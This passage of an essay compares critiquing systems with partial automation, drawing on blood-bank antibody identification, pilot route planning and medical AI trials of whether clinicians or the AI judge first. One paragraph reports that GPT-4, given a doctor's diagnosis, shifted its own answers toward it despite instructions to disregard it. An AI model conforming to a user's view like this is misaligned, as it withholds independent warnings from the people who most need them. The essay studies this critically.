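This case has weaknesses as evidence. Every route the pilots chose was reasonable, so the suggestion changed their thinking without causing a bad decision. Routes that people draw themselves will also differ from the computer's for reasons unrelated to storms. What pilots say aloud is an incomplete record of what they think, and sketching a route takes longer than accepting one, which leaves more time for remarks about the forecast.

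### When doing the work by hand was worse

The second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, favoured the computer. The storm looked smaller to the south, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight extra minutes. Three of the pilots in that group had not looked at the map of winds. Of the pilots who could request a route, only three looked at the winds, but nine took the better northern route. These pilots did better even though they were less engaged, as measured by the first of the three signs.

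Doing the work by hand didn't reliably prevent the serious mistake in the third case either. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it leg by leg, each time picking the leg that looked farthest from a storm. He never compared the whole route with a western one. He also used the forecast for a part of the flight so close to the start that he should have used the current weather, which showed no storms there. In the debriefing, he too preferred the western route. Another sketching pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than a reasonable western route would have.

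Layton and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to advise against too much automation so that people stay involved. They suggest having the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot must look at the data to choose between them. But they warn that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

### How much the flights add to the blood-bank result

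The flight experiment included a group that got no conclusions from the computer, which the blood-bank pilot seems to have lacked. Four of ten pilots chose a bad route when the computer suggested it, and one of ten did so without a suggestion, so the suggestion probably caused some of the errors. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe this result as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That description makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because the difference has a p-value of about 0.30 by Fisher's exact test.

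A second group may strengthen the result. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a report with almost the same title as the pilots' study, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. The 1997 paper covers all 57 people in both groups.

The handbook chapter that also describes the blood-bank studies reports that practitioners were 31 per cent more likely to select a very poor plan when the computer's suggestion misled them. This can't be a relative increase over the pilots who only sketched, since four pilots against one is an increase of 300 per cent. It may be a gap in percentage points for pilots and dispatchers together. If nine dispatchers used each version, there were 19 people per version, and a gap of six people would be 31.6 points. Pilots account for three of those six, so the dispatchers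 would have shown much the same effect, and the combined difference would be on the border of statistical significance. But the chapter also gives 31 per cent for the blood-bank pilot study, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

The flight experiment supports the claim that an early conclusion from a computer can mislead experts, which is half of the argument for critiquing. Nobody in it used a critic, so it does not show that a computer that comments later avoids the problem. It also gives little reason to think that it helps when people have to ask for the computer's conclusion, as the technologists with partial automation did. Three pilots chose the eastern route in the group that had to ask, and four in the group that did not.

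The effect could be larger or smaller in blood-bank work than in flight planning. It could be larger because a technologist receives a list of perhaps a dozen rule-outs, and if one is wrong, it doesn't stand out, whereas a pilot receives one route and can see all of it on a map. It could be smaller because a technologist who lets the computer do the rule-outs still has to explain the cells that reacted, and could suspect the weak anti-e from those cells unless a stronger antibody masks it.

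### Two judgements instead of one

Critiquing could also lead to fewer errors without making anyone more attentive. In partial automation, the computer may make a rule-out that no technologist checks, whereas in critiquing many errors remain only if both the technologist and the computer miss them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this could go. Suppose that on a difficult case 40 per cent of technologists working alone would wrongly rule out anti-e. With partial automation, the program makes that mistake for everyone. If the technologists are as alert as they would be alone, 60 per cent of them notice and correct it, and 40 per cent are wrong. The critiquing group starts with the same 40 per cent. The critic has the same bad rule and doesn't object to the rule-out, but one of its other checks, such as the one for unexplained positive reactions, leads half of these people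 to correct their answers. The final error rates are

partial automation: 40%

critiquing: 40% × 0.5 = 20%

Critiquing has halved the errors, and nobody has looked harder at a cell.

The hospital experiment fits this account without any appeal to engagement, because the critiques gave one group a second judgement. Layton and colleagues also saw value in a second judgement, and suggested that flight crews review routes proposed by dispatchers, or that dispatchers review routes proposed by crews.

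But this explanation holds only if the critic has something useful to contribute. If its only relevant rule is wrong, the second judgement adds nothing, and critiquing should work no better than partial automation when people are equally alert.

The account also has some difficulty explaining suggestions that make people worse than they would be alone, as seems to have happened in the third flight case, because a pilot reviewing a computer's route also combines two judgements. One possible reply is that a pilot who believes the program is usually right has good reason to give its route some weight, and will then make more errors on a case chosen because the program fails there. Such a pilot sees the problem and defers to the computer, whereas a disengaged pilot doesn't see it. The think-aloud records fit disengagement better, since the pilots who accepted the eastern route by default showed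 no sign of weighing the uncertainty around it.

### Measurements that would separate the accounts

An experiment with technologists could test the two accounts on cases outside the system's competence.

| Measurement | If engagement explains the gap | If combining judgements explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the critiquing group's answers before any message appears | They are already better than the answers given with partial automation | They are no better until the messages appear |
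| Add a group that gets no conclusions or critiques | Partial automation does worse than this group | Partial automation does about as well as this group |
| Apply the critic's other checks to the answers given with partial automation | Most of the gap remains | Most of the gap closes |
| Ask afterwards which cells reacted weakly | People with partial automation remember fewer | Both groups remember about the same number |

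Recording technologists' answers before they see any message is difficult because AIDA interrupted them in the middle of a case. An experimenter could hold back every message until the technologist had finished, but that would change how the critic works and might make it worse. Alternatively, the experimenter could count only the marks each person made before the first interruption.

Both accounts could be partly right. Suppose that 50 per cent of people with partial automation got the case wrong, compared with 40 per cent of those working alone and 20 per cent of those with critiques. Partial automation would then have added 10 points of error, which loss of engagement could explain, and the critic's second judgement would have removed 20. Only the added errors would be a reason not to let the computer fill in rule-outs, because a program that fills them in could also run the critic's checks.

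A more detailed record could also help separate the explanations within engagement. If eye-tracking showed that technologists never looked at the weak cells, that would suggest less effort or untriggered knowledge. If they looked but took the reactions for noise, that would suggest biased interpretation. The experimenter could offer some participants a bonus for accuracy and ask others, without mentioning anti-e, to write down the grade of every e-positive cell, to distinguish less effort from untriggered knowledge. The bonus should help people who weren't trying, and writing down the grades should help those who needed a reminder.

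### When no message appears

One objection to critiquing is that people can also come to rely on the critic. A technologist who knows the program flags mistakes may hurry through the rule-outs and wait for it to catch any errors. At the extreme, they could rule out every antibody and then restore the ones AIDA flags. They would technically have judged first, but without looking at the cells, so the program would in effect be doing the rule-outs, as in partial automation.

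A more careful person may still infer too much from the absence of a message. Suppose that on ordinary cases 10 of every 100 worksheets contain an error, and the critic flags nine of those and never objects to a correct one. Of the 91 worksheets with no message, 90 are right, so technologists learn that when no message appears, they are right about 99 per cent of the time. Now suppose that on a case outside the system's competence 40 of 100 worksheets are wrong and the critic flags none of them. None of the 100 technologists sees a message, so they cannot tell from the screen that their chance of being right has dropped to 60 per cent.

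Smith's group acknowledges that people may over-rely on a critic and describes the remedy as unexplored. AIDA's warning about weak reactions helps in cases where the designers foresaw the problem. The program could also list what it had checked, so that a technologist would see that it had accepted the rule-out of anti-e because of a single cell and had not considered the other three. The list might help the technologist notice the problem, but people may stop reading a list that appears on every case. Two decades later, *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Rayo, Smith and colleagues, 2017) proposed a conference panel on the wider problem of how a system's design affects people when a case is beyond what the system can handle.

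A laboratory could test whether its staff had come to depend on a critic. It could give them practice cases with the critic's messages turned off, without telling them, and compare their rule-outs with those of similar staff who had never used a critic. The students who trained with the tutor did better than the control students once its feedback was off, but they were using it to learn. Staff who had worked with a critic every day for years might do worse.

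## Later experiments on whether the person or the machine should judge first

Newer experiments, none of them involving antibodies, have tested the order of judgement directly. Most were in medicine and used systems that learned from data instead of following written rules. Their results conflict. In some, professionals who judged before seeing the computer's answer were better at rejecting its mistakes. In others the order made little difference, and in one, people who judged first seem to have done worse when the computer was wrong.

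### X-rays with the AI's answers shown or held back

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them.

The table gives their accuracy on the kinds of finding that radiologists disagree about least, where the correct answer is most certain.

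| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answers at once | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

The pattern fits the blood-bank pilot, but it is weak. The two figures for wrong answers have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the four-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points and could easily be chance. Those who judged first took about the same time as the others, averaging 191 seconds per image compared with 189.

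Even if the gaps are real, showing the AI's answers at once is better overall unless the AI is often wrong. It gains 2 points on findings the AI gets right and loses 4 points on those it gets wrong, so the gains and losses balance when the AI is wrong on one third of findings. This AI was wrong on only 6 per cent. At that rate, the radiologists who saw its answers at once would be about 1.6 points ahead overall, although they made more mistakes where the AI was wrong.

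The radiologists' responses to the AI's flags show its influence more clearly. The software put a red triangle beside any finding that the AI rated at least 60 per cent likely. An X-ray rated 59 per cent should look much like one rated 61 per cent, so a jump in diagnoses at 60 per cent suggests that people were following the triangle. The jump was 24 points among radiologists who saw the triangles at once and 11 points among those who judged first. The second group changed very few answers after the triangles appeared, so much of its jump probably came from the particular X-rays in the sample. The difference between the groups, roughly 13 points, is the extra effect of seeing the triangles early.

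The effect almost disappeared for findings that needed immediate medical care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67 per cent of the answers in the first group agreed with it, compared with 65 per cent in the second. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. Technologists who know that a missed antibody can kill might likewise check more carefully before accepting a rule-out, but nothing on the worksheet marks a faulty rule-out as urgent.

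The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. This kept them from adopting the AI's mistakes but also from correcting many of their own, since the AI alone was more accurate than either group.

### Doctors with a language model

A language model can explain its answer and argue about it, which might make a late second opinion harder to ignore. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Of these, 27 consulted the model from the start. The other 43 wrote down their own answers, gave them to the model along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them.

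Two graders scored each answer on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors who started with the model averaged 85 per cent. Those who judged first averaged 75 per cent before consulting it and 82 per cent afterwards. The three-point difference between the two assisted scores has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to +8 points, so it is unclear from this trial which order was better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who started with the model scored a statistically significant 8.9 per cent higher.

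They were also slightly faster, taking 631 seconds per case compared with 688. The gap widened to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors in the other group who had not followed the procedure.

These averages combine good and bad advice, so they don't show whether judging first protects a doctor from the model's mistakes. The model alone averaged 87 per cent, so protection from its bad advice could raise a doctor's average score only a little. Among doctors who had judged first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 per cent of cases after they consulted the model and rose in 36 per cent. Bad advice probably caused some of the declines.

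The trial also showed that the language model's diagnoses apparently shifted towards the doctor's when it received them first, sometimes despite an instruction to disregard them. Everett's team compared the doctors' diagnoses with the model's in 29 cases from each group. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the model's list in 48 per cent of cases when the doctor had answered first, and in 3 per cent when the model had. A critic with this bias gives its warning least often to the people who most need one. AIDA could not have had this problem, because its rules used only the test results and a confident wrong mark could not affect them. A designer could restore that independence by having the language model solve the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

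*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) reports a result much more favourable to judging first. Physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses, as the airline pilots had done while planning routes. Some received the AI's advice after an initial diagnosis, some received it together with the clinical information, and some received none. Those who judged first were the most accurate, and those without advice were the least accurate. Physicians who judged first also distinguished correct from incorrect advice better than those who received it with the clinical information. Yin's team attributes this to more thorough processing of the clinical information and closer attention to the AI's reasoning, as the engagement account predicts. The abstract ranks the three groups but does not give the size of the differences.

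Accuracy can also improve while engagement falls. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes laboratory teams that made better predictions when they received an algorithm's advice early, because they adopted it more readily. These teams also put less effort into working out together how the parts of the problem were related. An early answer had a similar effect in the second flight-planning case, where pilots who could request a route did less checking but made better choices.

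### A group that judged first and then gave way

The strongest evidence against judging first comes from *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026). They tested PULSE, a program that combines a language model with a search of the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, many of them very rare. PULSE alone named the correct main diagnosis in 47 cases, or 57 per cent. Junior specialists working alone did so in 35 per cent.

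Five junior specialists diagnosed every case themselves and then reviewed PULSE's answer. Another three junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) saw PULSE's answer from the start. Both groups were about equally accurate overall. One can also calculate from the published percentages how many cases each doctor got right when PULSE was right and when it was wrong. The ranges run from the lowest-scoring doctor in each group to the highest.

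| | Correct when PULSE was right (of 47) | Correct when PULSE was wrong (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 37 to 43 | 0 to 3 |
| Saw PULSE's answer from the start | 27 to 41 | 3 to 14 |

Of the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, doctors who judged first each got at most three right, while those who saw its answer from the start each got at least three right, and one got 14. Huang's team warns that doctors were particularly susceptible to bad suggestions that came early, but these counts suggest that early suggestions misled them less.

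The two groups were different people, only 11 in total, and partly at different levels of training. The doctors who saw PULSE's answers early may have been more stubborn, which would also explain why some of them rejected so many correct answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that making an initial diagnosis reliably protects a person from a later bad suggestion.

Judging first led the veterinary radiologists to ignore the AI and the junior specialists to follow it. One likely reason is that the junior specialists had more to gain by changing their minds. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their daily work. The junior specialists faced diseases that some of them had probably never seen, and their first answers were wrong about two times in three. PULSE was right more often than they were, so it was sensible for them to defer to it,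 although doing so led them to the wrong answer when PULSE was wrong.

Whether the person or the machine judges first may also depend on the person's experience, whatever the software does. A 2026 study of skin diagnosis found that wrong explanations from an AI misled lay people but not clinicians. Its lead author, Xuhai Xu, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. Someone who recognises a rash at a glance has judged it before reading the screen. Ruling out a dozen antibodies takes longer, so a technologist is less likely to have finished before the computer's list appears.

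Experience does not reliably protect readers from wrong suggestions either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

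### Mistakes people would have made without the AI

When a doctor agrees with a wrong suggestion, the suggestion may not be the cause, because a case that misleads the AI can also mislead a person. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to tell how often that happens. Thirteen family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation, while in the others it ran in the background and showed the doctor nothing.

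When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 56 per cent of the doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis, compared with 39 per cent of those who could not. By that estimate, about two thirds of the apparent overreliance would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Across all consultations, the assistant raised the share in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis by 12 points and made consultations about 11 per cent longer. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

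People who judge first can also abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants interpreted images before and after receiving an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of the assessments, an expert who had been right alone adopted the AI's error. After two weeks, the experts were presumably judging each image afresh, so their first estimates did little to protect them from the AI's errors.

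Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither shows whether that order would have done more damage. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) has the same limitation, because clinicians judged first in all seven of the clinical studies it reanalyses. Researchers like this arrangement because it records people's judgments before the AI influences them.

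A 2026 mammography study addresses another concern, that people read too much into a critic's failure to object. The test set contained 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that on these 14, radiologists working without the AI had 32 per cent higher sensitivity, meaning that they found more of the cancers. The AI had only failed to mark a cancer, much as a critic with a bad rule fails to object to a faulty rule-out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes radiologists reading the images first without the AI and then with it, so even having seen the same images before did not prevent the loss.

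### A second opinion compared with a critique

AIDA flagged problems with individual steps during the analysis. When an AI instead gives its own diagnosis after the doctor has finished, considering it means reopening finished work, which may be why the radiologists changed so little.

A second opinion also gives an alternative answer. A technologist whom AIDA warned about a single-dose cell still had to find a better cell and interpret it. A doctor who reads a different diagnosis can adopt it without redoing the reasoning, as the junior specialists may have done with PULSE. GPT-4 in Everett's trial was partly a critic because it commented on each of the doctor's diagnoses, but it gave its own list at the same time.

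The groups that saw the AI's answer first are also an imperfect match for partial automation, because the AI proposed answers to the main question and not just to a subtask, usually without being asked.

*AI Consult*, the program tested in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), is a closer modern counterpart to AIDA. It checks separate parts of a clinician's record of a visit, including the notes and the treatment, and gives a red rating where it detects a serious problem. The study compares ratings in visits with and without the AI and distinguishes the first check from the final one. Such records could show whether clinicians correct a problem after a warning. The results are harder to judge than those in a blood bank, where an antibody test case has a known answer, because physicians who rated the quality of the diagnoses agreed with one another only 69 per cent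 of the time.

The computers also make different kinds of errors. A person can read AIDA's rules and work out when they will fail. PULSE has no such rules, so Huang's team could identify its tendencies only by looking at its mistakes. It tended to choose rarer and more elaborate diagnoses than the evidence supported, and to suggest cancer when a case contained an alarming sign such as a lump. GPT-4 sometimes gave different doctors different recommendations for the same case.

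This inconsistency makes a learned model harder to trust, but it also allows a check that would be useless with a rule-based program. PULSE generates diagnoses several times and keeps the ones that recur. This can remove occasional errors but not those the model makes every time, and PULSE was still wrong on 35 of the 82 cases.

### Antibody identification today

Blood banks have since automated much of the work that the Ohio State technologists did by hand. Analysers can pipette the patient's plasma and the test cells into gel cards or plates, incubate and spin them, photograph the results and grade each reaction. Software can then do the rule-outs and propose an answer. The technologist must still check doubtful reactions, consider past transfusions and pregnancies, choose extra cells, type the patient's own cells and decide what to report.

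In both modern programs described earlier, Bio-Rad's and the one that HMC uses, the computer judges before the technologist does, so neither program critiques conclusions the technologist has already reached. HMC's program is close to the partial automation that did worse in the pilot.

With so few samples, Bio-Rad's figure of 92 per cent agreement is compatible with a true rate of about 80 to 97 per cent. Hiding the software's answers from the human operator was the right way to measure the software, but it doesn't show how often a technologist who reads the software's answer first would notice that it was wrong.

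Laboratories are also taking an interest in newer AI. In December 2025 Versiti, an American blood centre, recorded an advanced course for physicians and laboratory staff on using AI in antibody identification. Published tests of language models in transfusion medicine have mostly covered other tasks. Hurley, Schroeder and Hess (2023) gave three models tasks that needed only knowledge and judgement, such as reading a short case and deciding whether the patient should receive red cells.

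The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Pathology* cites a study in which GPT-4 scored 0.92 on transfusion questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also reports that ChatGPT recommended Rh immune globulin to prevent anti-K in pregnancy, but that treatment prevents anti-D, not anti-K. These models are several generations old, so the mistake is poor evidence about current ones. Answering a question about prevention is also very different from interpreting a panel where a strong antibody hides a weak one.

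No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how accurately a language model, or any other learned model, identifies antibodies from a panel. No one appears to have repeated the comparison between critiquing and partial automation in a blood bank, with either the older kind of software or learned models.
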